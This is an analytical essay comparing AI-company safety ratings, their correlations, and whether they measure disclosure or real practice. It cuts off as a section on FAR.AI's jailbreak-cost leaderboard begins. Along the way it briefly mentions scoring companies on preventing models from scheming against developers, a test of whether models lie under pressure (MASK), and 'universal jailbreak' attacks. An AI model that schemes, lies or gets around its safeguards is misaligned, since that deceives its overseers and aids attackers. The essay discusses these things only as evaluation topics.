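SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the scores in the table are no longer current. Several companies have also replaced the frameworks that were scored. Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta both issued new versions in April 2026. Anthropic's score could have risen or fallen, because the Institute's reviewers criticised version 3.0 for retreating on pauses, but the Institute also credited the company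 with commitments to third-party audits. OpenAI and xAI still had their 2025 frameworks in June 2026, so their scores in the table should be less out of date.

Anthropic led OpenAI by about one point. OpenAI would have come out ahead if it had scored one step higher, 75% instead of 50%, on three criteria weighted as heavily as those on decision-making. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere was 26 points, which is far too large to be explained by how a grader reads a few sentences.

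Governance has the highest ceiling, at 75%, but its median score is only 20%. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas they are still inventing ways to analyse AI risk. But some of the best provisions come from only one company. For example, only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion, while the median was zero.

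The peer ceiling helps counter the argument that stronger commitments are impractical, because some competitor has already published each of them. But it is biased upward. It uses only the highest score on each criterion, so one overgenerous score can raise it, while an overly harsh score usually makes no difference. Adding a company can also raise the ceiling but never lower it. Still, the ceiling has been fairly stable. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes an earlier version of SaferAI's ratings page, with a ceiling of 53% and a top score of 35%.

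No company scored more than 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. Amazon and G42 came closest to such a commitment by indicating that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. Meta scored highest for modelling how harm could come about, with 41%. It describes concrete scenarios, such as an AI system carrying out an entire cyberattack on a well-protected company, and lists the abilities a model would need.

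The table leaves out companies that haven't published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai had promised one but not delivered it, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise at the Seoul summit. SaferAI didn't score any of them, so Cohere came last only among companies that had published a framework.

The choice of benchmark also affects how low the scores are. Anthropic scored 82% in the 2023 review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but 34% from SaferAI. Its policies almost certainly hadn't worsened that much. The Centre used a list of practices that the government had written for AI companies, while SaferAI compared a young industry with much older ones and calls its own benchmark aspirational. The Centre published its scoring spreadsheet, in which readers can enter different scores and see how the totals change.

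### When the method changes

When SaferAI released the second edition of its ratings in July 2025, the press reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower than in October 2024 and that OpenAI had overtaken Google. SaferAI had changed both its scale and the evidence it considered, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the two companies had become less careful. The first edition considered all public documents, including system cards and research papers, while the second, as Semafor reported at the time, reviewed the companies' safety frameworks.

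Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper. The first edition could give credit for that. Under the new rules, the work counts only if the framework commits the company to it, so Anthropic could lose points even if its testing stayed the same. Campos explained that Google DeepMind similarly scored low, despite some good safety research, because its policies contain few solid commitments.

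Stelling and colleagues give sensible reasons for the change. A framework formally commits a company to continuing a practice, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, which gave them an advantage under the old rules. System cards also vary so much in detail, even within one company, that they are hard to grade consistently. However, the new results are still not comparable with the old ones. The paper also says that SaferAI keeps its method fixed over time so that readers can track companies, which can be true only of the editions since 2025.

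Some frameworks did get weaker. xAI's draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 dropped them, as anyone can confirm by comparing the two. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. The fall in Anthropic's score between 2024 and 2025 is much weaker evidence that a framework got weaker, because there is no way to tell how much of the fall came from the change in scoring method.

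### AI Lab Watch

On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman scored companies against a personal list of what they should do to avert catastrophe. Each category begins with a recommendation, and a percentage shows how far each company follows it. The category weights reflect Stein-Perlman's view of which actions matter most.

In the category on sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to report incidents, risks and capabilities but keep some capabilities research private, presumably because publishing it could help others build dangerous models sooner. A company that published everything would do very well on a pure measure of transparency but would not be following this recommendation. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35% in this category, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored zero.

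The planning category is based on the view that companies should prepare for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that "safety isn't easy". Someone who expects such capabilities to take decades will find it less alarming that most companies scored 0% or 1%. SaferAI's criteria depend less on a particular forecast, although they are also based on the view that a company should prepare for risks that have not yet appeared.

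Stein-Perlman was the only grader and has doubts about the numbers, so the evidence on the site deserves more weight than its percentages. The ratings are also out of date. The Future of Life Institute says they were last updated on 15 September 2025, and updates to a companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, stopped two weeks earlier.

### The GovAI grading rubric

A framework could score well with SaferAI and still fail to keep anyone safe, for example if the company set its danger thresholds too high. Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, proposed a grading method that addresses this more directly. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) grades frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria.

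Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it, which depends partly on whether the responsible staff have enough authority and resources. The other two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern whether outsiders can find out both of these things. Alaga and colleagues suggested grading by surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, read one another's reasoning and then grade again. They did not grade any companies themselves.

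Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion like robustness doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. Two experts could easily give the same framework a B and a D for robustness, and a company given the D might not know what to fix. SaferAI's narrower criteria mostly avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the provisions would work together. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. That seems plausible, but they did not test it by grading the frameworks both ways.

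### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A developer earns one point for each of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators by disclosing the relevant information. The first edition covered how developers build their models, what the models are like, and how they are distributed and used. One indicator was the amount of energy used to build the model, and a developer could earn that point by publishing the figure, however large it was.

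The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the third edition. Developers were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models and with what effects. But the researchers had also added indicators on how companies acquire data, what data they have on use, and how they monitor use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Excluding xAI, which scored 14, the average would have been about 43. The 17-point fall is therefore difficult to interpret, for the same reason as the press reports about SaferAI's second edition. A comparison of the same companies on the same indicators would be better evidence of whether developers had become more secretive.

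Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also separates transparency from safety. It lists transparency, fairness and privacy among the core properties of responsible AI, and puts safety and security in a different group, on managing risk.

SaferAI and the Transparency Index both score what companies publish. The Transparency Index gives points for disclosing information, so a reader can check IBM's 95 points by finding what IBM disclosed. SaferAI scores the commitments in a company's safety framework. A reader can check whether Anthropic's framework contains the commitments behind its 34% by reading it, but would need access to the company to find out whether Anthropic keeps them.

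## Do the ratings agree with one another?

The main raters all put Anthropic first and mostly agree on which companies do badly. They disagree about how to rank the companies in between, especially Meta and Google DeepMind. Their agreement is limited evidence of convergent validity because the raters share some of their evidence and only a handful of companies appear in more than one rating.

July 2025 is the best date for comparing the ratings, because the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI published theirs on the same day that month and Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scorecard was current as of 13 July. The table also includes later scores from SaferAI, given in the paper by Stelling and colleagues, and from the July 2026 Index.

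| Company | Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI, later paper | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 35% | 27% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 33% | 17% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 20% | 21% | 20% | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 18% | 3% | 16% | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 22% | 5% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | – | – | – | 0.88 |
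| DeepSeek | 0.37 | – | 1% | – | 0.47 |

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have different standards for a score of 100%, so their percentages can't be compared directly. xAI, for example, got 18% from SaferAI and 3% from AI Lab Watch. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. It is safer to compare how each rater ranks the companies.

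### Working out the rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Five companies appear in both the Index and SaferAI's ratings for July 2025:

| Company | Index rank | SaferAI rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
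| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6. For *n* companies, the formula is 1 − (6 × the sum of the squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the Index and AI Lab Watch, and 0.7 for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

Five companies are too few to establish much, even though the agreement looks fairly strong. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those correlate with the Index's order at 0.7 or higher. Two raters who ranked the companies at random would therefore agree at least this closely about 12% of the time.

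The correlation also depends on small differences in score. xAI beat Meta by only 0.17 points in the Index, and Meta beat Google DeepMind by two percentage points at SaferAI. Reversing either result would raise the correlation to 0.9, and reversing both would make the two rankings identical. But if OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic at SaferAI, where the gap was also two percentage points, the correlation would have been 0.6.

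The choice of companies also affects the correlation. SaferAI left out Z.ai and DeepSeek because they had no framework. If the two shared last place in its ratings, the correlation would rise to 0.88, even though this would add no information about the five companies at issue.

The correlation is 0.9 between the July 2026 Index and the scores from SaferAI's later paper. Random rankings would agree at least that closely only about 4% of the time. SaferAI's order did not change, so the whole increase comes from xAI falling below Meta in the latest Index. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, which is closer in date to SaferAI's paper, xAI was still 0.07 ahead of Meta and the correlation was still 0.7. The 0.9 correlation is also based on evidence from different times, since several companies had rewritten their frameworks by June 2026.

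Comparing more companies would help show whether the ratings agree, but only five are rated in both SaferAI's paper and the July 2026 Index. The paper rates seven others, and the Index rates four others.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

The clearest disagreement is over how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and note that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. (The July 2025 scorecard has Google DeepMind at 21%.) The Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

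Scoring two or three criteria one step differently could reverse Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's ratings. The more important question is why SaferAI rates the companies about equally when the other two raters see a large gap.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the result to their focus on written commitments. Meta makes more explicit commitments to model how its systems could cause harm and to monitor them after release. Google DeepMind covers more kinds of risk but leaves itself more discretion about what to do. It is the only one of the twelve companies to include all four kinds that SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

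AI Lab Watch also gives credit for work a company has already done. Google DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1% for testing their models for dangerous capabilities. For supporting safety research, Google DeepMind scored 56% and Meta 28%. A company with an active research team and a vague policy will do much better on this scorecard than in SaferAI's ratings.

SaferAI's earlier ratings support this explanation. Chow reported that before SaferAI began scoring only frameworks, it rated Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta "very weak". The later change in their order can't be clearly attributed to the new rules, because Meta published its first framework in February 2025 and would probably have gained some points under the old rules too.

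### Can one company be the safest?

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. This is a reasonable conclusion for Meta and Google DeepMind. A customer can use SaferAI's ratings to learn what a company has promised and AI Lab Watch to learn what research it has published.

But the same answer weakens the case for calling any company "the safest", as Krishan called Anthropic after it came first in the July 2026 Index. If the raters measure different things, Anthropic's three first places show only that it has the highest total on three different lists.

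Anthropic doesn't lead on every part of those lists either. SaferAI rated OpenAI higher on identifying and analysing risks. AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind higher on planning, on preventing models from scheming against their developers, and on preparing to protect its models from the most capable attackers. The last two leads are small, at 8% to 3% and 5% to 3%, and all four scores are very low.

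Anthropic's overall lead on AI Lab Watch is fairly robust to changes in the category weights. Google DeepMind does best relative to Anthropic in planning, which counts for 6% of the total. That weight would have to rise to about 39%, with the others shrinking in proportion, before Google DeepMind took first place. Anthropic came first under three quite different scoring systems, but second place varied. It went to OpenAI in the Index and at SaferAI, and to Google DeepMind on AI Lab Watch.

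Accepting SaferAI's answer too readily is also risky, because a rater could explain away any disagreement by saying that it measures something else. Two raters that assess the same thing ought to agree. Safety frameworks are the obvious place to check this, because both SaferAI and the Index grade them, but the two have not always graded them separately.

### Shared evidence

The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index included SaferAI's assessment of the companies' frameworks, so comparing the two ratings for that month partly compares SaferAI's assessment with itself. The Index also used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research as evidence on existential safety.

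The arrangement has since become looser. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was leaving the scoring of frameworks to its own panel and had updated AI Lab Watch's list with newer research and companies the list didn't cover. Borrowing also goes the other way. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for their point about Grok 4 and xAI's draft thresholds.

One way to check how much of the agreement this sharing creates is to remove the frameworks domain from the July 2025 Index and average the other five. All five companies stay in the same order, and the correlation with SaferAI is still 0.7. The Institute published only letter grades for most domains, but both results hold for any scores that fit those letters. Removing existential safety too leaves the top three in order and almost certainly keeps xAI ahead of Meta.

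The imported assessment therefore doesn't explain the correlation, but the raters' reliance on the same sources might. All three read much the same company publications, and a company that publishes a lot gives each of them more to reward, which removing one domain can't correct for.

### Lessons from corporate sustainability ratings

Investors have faced the same problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance practices. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six major agencies and found that correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Correlations were lowest for governance, where they averaged 0.30.

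Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, by contrast, have a correlation above 0.9. Credit agencies try to predict whether a borrower will repay its debts, and the borrower eventually repays or defaults. No comparable event shows whether a company has treated its workers well, or whether an AI company has managed a risk that hasn't yet materialised.

Berg and colleagues compared ESG ratings using ordinary correlations, which reflect the size of the gaps between companies as well as their order. By the same measure, the July 2025 correlations for the five AI companies are 0.92 between the Index and AI Lab Watch, 0.86 between the Index and SaferAI, and 0.68 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. AI raters appear to agree more than ESG agencies do, but the ESG study covered hundreds of companies, and its agencies did not import one another's assessments the way the Index did. A large gap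 between Anthropic and xAI can also produce a high correlation even if the raters disagree about the companies between them.

The study's more useful contribution is its explanation of why raters disagree. Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' roughly 700 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then split the disagreement into three parts:

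- **Scope** is what a rater chooses to assess. One agency might include lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Measurement** is how a rater assesses something. Two agencies might both rate labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits from workers.
- **Weights** are how much each item counts towards the total.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. This is a problem for people who use the ratings, because someone who cares about lobbying can choose an agency that covers it, but can't easily tell which of two agencies has measured labour practices correctly.

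Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to score it higher on individual categories. AI ratings could easily show the same effect, because some of the Index's reviewers grade the same company in several domains, and at SaferAI one researcher drafted the scores for three of the four dimensions.

### Splitting the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind

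Weights explain very little of the gap between AI Lab Watch and SaferAI. Google DeepMind beat Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no set of weights could have put Meta ahead, even though Stein-Perlman calls the weights "largely judgment calls". At SaferAI, the weights do affect which company is narrowly ahead. Google DeepMind would lead by less than a point if risk treatment, where it did better than Meta, counted for 40% of the total and the other three dimensions for 20% each.

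Differences in what the ratings cover explain much more of the disagreement. Before rounding, Google DeepMind scored 16.4 points higher than Meta on AI Lab Watch. Testing for dangerous capabilities accounted for 7.6 of those points and safety research for 3.9, together about 70% of the gap. SaferAI credits these two kinds of work only if a company's framework commits to them.

The raters also disagree somewhat about measurement, which doesn't fit SaferAI's claim that the ratings only measure different things. In December 2025 the Index gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+, under the same four headings that SaferAI uses. Those grades are at least 0.6 points apart on the Index's scale, while SaferAI gave the two companies almost the same score. The Index's reviewers may have given some headings more weight than others, or worked from different versions of the frameworks.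 If not, the two raters judged the same documents differently.

Disagreement between the ratings wouldn't be surprising. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), two researchers used the same criteria to score 16 companies on 30 indicators. They at first agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), often because the commitments were ambiguous. Tests of models have a similar problem. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that scores depended on how the tests were run.

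Differences in scope seem to explain most of the disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind, whereas differences in measurement explain most of the disagreement among ESG ratings. One pair of companies isn't enough to show whether scope matters most in AI ratings generally. Repeating the ESG study for AI companies would require a score from each rater on every indicator, but the Index's reviewers grade only whole domains.

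## Do the ratings measure safety or disclosure?

The ratings mostly measure what companies publish and promise. SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index score only this. The AI Safety Index also scores other things, but a company could improve on about half of its 37 indicators just by publishing or signing something. Only five of the 37 record how a company's models behaved or what harm they did.

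### Sorting the Index's indicators

That count depends on the rule used to sort the indicators. An indicator belongs under disclosure if a company that has done nothing on it could honestly improve just by publishing or signing a document. It belongs under practice if the company would also have to change what it does, and outsiders could at least partly check the change. Indicators that record test results or harm belong under outcomes. The table applies this rule to the Future of Life Institute's definitions for July 2026.

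| Domain | Disclosure | Practice | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Explaining how testers drew out a model's full abilities | Dangerous-capability tests; trials of how far a model helps people cause harm; independent review of tests; outside testing before release; bug bounties | – |
| Current harms | – | Protecting safeguards from retraining; watermarking; user privacy; military use | Four benchmark indicators; major incidents and the response to them |
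| Safety frameworks | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance | – | – |
| Existential safety | Published strategy | Monitoring of models used internally; safety research; support for outside research | – |
| Governance | Openness of the whistleblowing policy; quality of that policy | Legal structure; reporting culture and track record | – |
| Information sharing | System prompts; behaviour specifications; G7 reporting; EU Code of Practice; Seoul commitments; the Institute's survey; a statement on superintelligence; incident reporting; openness about extreme risks; positions on safety laws | – | – |
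| **Total** | **18** | **14** | **5** |

A few placements are debatable. Improving a whistleblowing policy gives staff new rights as well as changing the text, and a company's position on a bill can involve months of lobbying. Moving both to the practice group would leave 16 indicators in each of the first two groups. It is harder to argue that more of the indicators measure outcomes. The Institute describes only one of its six domains, current harms, as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes", and four of that domain's nine indicators are about practice.

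The six domains count equally regardless of how many indicators each contains, so the number of indicators of each type is only a rough guide to that type's influence on the overall score. If reviewers also gave equal weight to the indicators within each domain, disclosure would make up 49% of the score, practice 42% and outcomes 9%. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the real shares may differ. But outcomes could not make up more than 17%, because all the outcome indicators are in one domain.

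The practice indicators depend on disclosure too, since most of the evidence comes from the companies. The grading sheet lists dangerous-capability tests as "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which may have run no tests or run some without disclosing them. Z.ai told the Institute in its survey answers that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Readers learn more from this answer than from Alibaba's silence, but both companies got an F for risk assessment.

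One disclosure indicator records whether a company answered the Institute's survey. The Institute publishes the answers, which makes them useful to readers. But a company that truthfully reported poor practices would score higher on this indicator than a safer competitor that declined to answer. The direct effect is small. With equal weights, going from an F to an A on this indicator would add 0.4 to a company's information sharing score and about 0.07 to its overall score. But OpenAI's overall score fell by less than half that much between the last two editions.

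### Ranking the companies on outcomes

One way to test how much disclosure affects the ranking is to rank the companies on current harms alone. The last column below instead ranks them by their letter grades for safety frameworks and information sharing, the two domains that consist entirely of disclosure indicators.

| Company | Overall rank | Current harms grade | Rank on current harms | Rank on the two disclosure domains |
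|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | B- | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | C | 2= | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | C | 2= | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | D- | 6= | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | C- | 4= | 6= |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | C- | 4= | 6= |
| xAI | 7 | F | 8= | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | D- | 6= | 8= |
| Mistral | 9 | F | 8= | 8= |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the top three places either way, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie on current harms. Their lead therefore doesn't come from disclosure alone.

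The weight given to outcomes matters more lower in the ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each score at least 0.7 points higher than Meta on current harms. On the other five domains, Meta averages about 1.4 and the two Chinese companies about 0.7 each. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes would therefore rank both companies above Meta, while the Index ranks them below it.

The overall ranking looks more like the disclosure ranking than the outcome ranking, partly because the two disclosure domains make up a third of the total and current harms only a sixth.

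The test doesn't show that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud make safer products than Meta. Muse Spark, the Meta model in the Index, has no results on the four benchmarks, while both Chinese companies have results on all of them. Meta's D- must come from the other five indicators, or from reviewers who marked it down for the missing results. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict on children's safety, but it was about Meta's platforms in general. The Chinese companies also get credit for watermarks that Chinese law requires.

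Alibaba's entry under major incidents includes survey answers about emergency drills and how quickly it can withdraw a model, but the Institute says Alibaba did not return the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did return it and which the Institute credits with "incident-response infrastructure". If so, Alibaba's C- may be too high.

### Limits that the raters state

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of this. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, which tends to leave out practices that companies keep private. It accepts that this may undervalue safety culture.

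The Index, for example, covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but not how they protect model weights. A company could carefully test whether its model helps hackers break into a bank and still leave the model's weights easy to steal.

The Institute also reports that what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say publicly differs from what their companies do, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the parts of the Index that grade stated commitments.

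SaferAI also acknowledges the limits of its ratings. Stelling and colleagues check only whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good or kept, so a company could get credit for promising an audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. A careful company that publishes little can therefore score too low, and a careless one that publishes a lot can score too high. Stelling and colleagues say outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

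### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. At the Seoul summit a year earlier, the company had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and being transparent about its risk assessments and their outcomes. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless".

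Stelling and colleagues cite the release of Grok 4 as a failure to follow through on xAI's own framework. The Seoul commitment is a better basis for that criticism. The only framework xAI had at the time was a draft from February 2025. In it, xAI (2025) said it "may publish" certain information, including benchmark results for "relevant audiences". The draft also covered only models not yet in development, which may have excluded Grok 4.

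xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release. In its final framework, dated the same day, xAI (2025) no longer included the draft's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The draft had suggested 30% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 15% on a test of practical virology. Stelling and colleagues call these specific thresholds, but the draft gave them only as examples beside a blank "X%" and left the real figures for a later version. The final version never supplied them.

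xAI's safety framework set two limits on a model's behaviour. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Limiting harmful answers can be a reasonable alternative to limiting what a model knows, because a model that refuses to help is less useful to an attacker. But 1 in 20 is a loose limit if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of getting an answer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model.

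SaferAI's scores don't reflect these problems well. xAI scored the same as Anthropic on risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes thresholds. In July 2025, the month it released Grok 4, xAI also had the highest score of five companies for naming who is responsible for each risk.

xAI has since published more. In December 2025 xAI (2025) issued a new framework that it says complies with California's Senate Bill 53. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) even lists corrections that the company made five days after first publishing it, including to the MASK results. The card shows that xAI has become more open about its tests. Whether its models have become safer is a separate question.

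### When silence hides good practice

When Grok 4 came out, nobody outside xAI could tell whether the company had tested it thoroughly and kept the results private, or had barely tested it. A rater that works from documents has this problem with every company that says little:

| | Publishes its tests and their results | Publishes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong practice** | High score, deserved | Low score, undeserved |
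| **Weak practice** | Low score, deserved | Low score, deserved |

A careful company and a careless one look the same in the ratings if neither reports its tests. Truthful published results make companies easier to tell apart, because a critical reader can see whether the tests were poor or the model failed them.

The table assumes that companies disclose what they have done, but raters base much of their scores on what companies say they will do. A careless company that publishes impressive promises and few results can get a high score it doesn't deserve, especially from SaferAI.

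### The accountability defence

Raters can reasonably reply that disclosure is worth rewarding because nobody can hold a company to a plan they haven't seen. In the xAI case, for example, critics could object to the missing thresholds only because xAI had published both the draft and the final version.

An older rating, the 2018 index from Ranking Digital Rights, also provides some evidence. The index scores technology companies on privacy and free expression. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* describes research by Kogen, who reviewed the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. Kogen found that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

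Campaigners can use accurate information about a company's openness without knowing how safe its products are. This is a good reason to publish a disclosure score, but it doesn't make the score a measure of safety.

### The unraveling argument

A stronger defence is that a company's silence is evidence about its safety. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, sellers with good news will reveal it and buyers can assume the worst about those who stay silent. Economists call this "unraveling".

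Suppose four AI companies have true safety levels of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and customers know these four levels but not which company has which. If all four stay silent, customers assume each is at the average of 50. The companies at 80 and 60 gain by publishing proof of their levels. Customers then know that the two silent companies average 30, so the company at 40 publishes as well. Only the company at 20 is left, and customers can work out its level from its silence.

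The argument needs several conditions to hold:

- companies can prove what they disclose
- disclosure costs them little
- customers know that the company has the information
- customers care about it and treat silence as bad news

AI companies meet these conditions only in part. Raters usually can't verify what a company reports, so a company with bad news might publish a flattering account instead of staying silent. A company may also be silent because it ran no tests and has no results to hide. Its silence would then be a sign of bad practice, but it would give raters little information about how dangerous the model is.

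Raters don't always count missing information against a company either. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after the company was already using the model widely in-house. The Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't say when their outside tests took place, and neither received that recommendation. OpenAI still ranked first in the domain, so its candour may have done it little harm, but a competitor could reasonably conclude that leaving the question blank was safer.

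*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only four of thirteen companies reported their risk tests when they released a model: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. If unraveling worked well, nearly all of them would have done so. Companies disclosed more about what their models can do, which helps them sell the models. Unraveling seems to work better for capabilities, which customers clearly want to know about, than for risks.

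Google's absence from the four could also mislead readers into thinking that it doesn't test for risks. The AI Safety Index gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment that same month. Nolan reported that Google had released models before publishing their system cards, so a company that hasn't published a system card by release day may still publish one later.

The Index's survey offers some support for the argument. The four companies that didn't answer it all finished below the five that did. That alone proves little, because the Index rewards disclosure. But the companies that answered also did better on current harms, where their letter grades average 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the others. Silence therefore seems somewhat informative, though nine companies is a small sample and the reviewers knew who had answered.

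### When legal risk makes silence rational

The least realistic condition is that disclosure costs little. Companies risk fines in California for breaking their own frameworks, but lawsuits may matter more. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI. They cite its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as evidence that the company deliberately removed safety protocols. The Index rewards companies for publishing such documents. In the New Mexico case, the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. That verdict gives any company a reason to say less about safety.

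Even a careful company may therefore decide to publish little, which could make silence weaker evidence of weak safety practices. Suppose half of all companies have strong practices, and 80% of them publish detailed results, compared with 30% of companies with weak practices. A silent company then has a 22% chance of having strong practices. If legal advice cuts the share of companies with strong practices that publish to 50%, that chance rises to 42%. Silence would still count against a company, but a reader who assumed that every silent company had weak practices would be wrong about 42% of them.

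Stelling and colleagues answer that legal exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. That is a good argument for companies to accept the risk, but it doesn't help a rater judge whether a company that refuses has weak practices.

Senate Bill 53 also makes it harder for companies to disclose nothing. A large developer must now publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Releasing a model without a safety report, as happened with Grok 4, could now break the law. Companies can still choose how much detail to give, so raters will increasingly have to deal with vague reports rather than missing ones.

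### Is a bad policy a sign of bad practice?

The last defence is that a policy that looks inadequate on paper probably is inadequate. Stelling and colleagues designed their criteria around practices they think companies should document publicly. They argue that a low-scoring framework, taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management.

An omission is the most convincing evidence of a missing practice when the company could easily have written the practice down. If a framework doesn't specify who can stop a release, the company may well not have decided, since naming a committee takes little effort and there is no obvious reason to keep its existence secret. A missing numerical threshold is weaker evidence, because the company may have a figure that its lawyers don't want to publish.

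Whistleblowing policies allow a partial check of whether the ratings measure safety or disclosure. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one by the time of the July 2026 Index. Meta shared details of a reasonable policy through the survey, which someone relying on public documents might have missed. The panel also found that the track records of Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies, so even a decent policy was a poor guide to how these companies treated staff who spoke up.

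## Do higher-rated companies have safer models and fewer incidents?

Higher-rated companies tend to have safer models, though mainly at the two ends of the ranking. In independent tests published in July and December 2026, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly did well and xAI's Grok mostly did badly, in line with their grades. Google DeepMind's models ranged from the best to the worst. Incidents are much harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic account for the best-documented cases of 2026, but both publish what they find, so outsiders can't tell whether lower-rated companies had fewer incidents or just reported fewer.

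### The cost of defeating a model's safeguards

For its July 2026 leaderboard, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts that sought help with chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines a "universal jailbreak" as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so a single success doesn't count. A model's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools, so a higher score means better protection.

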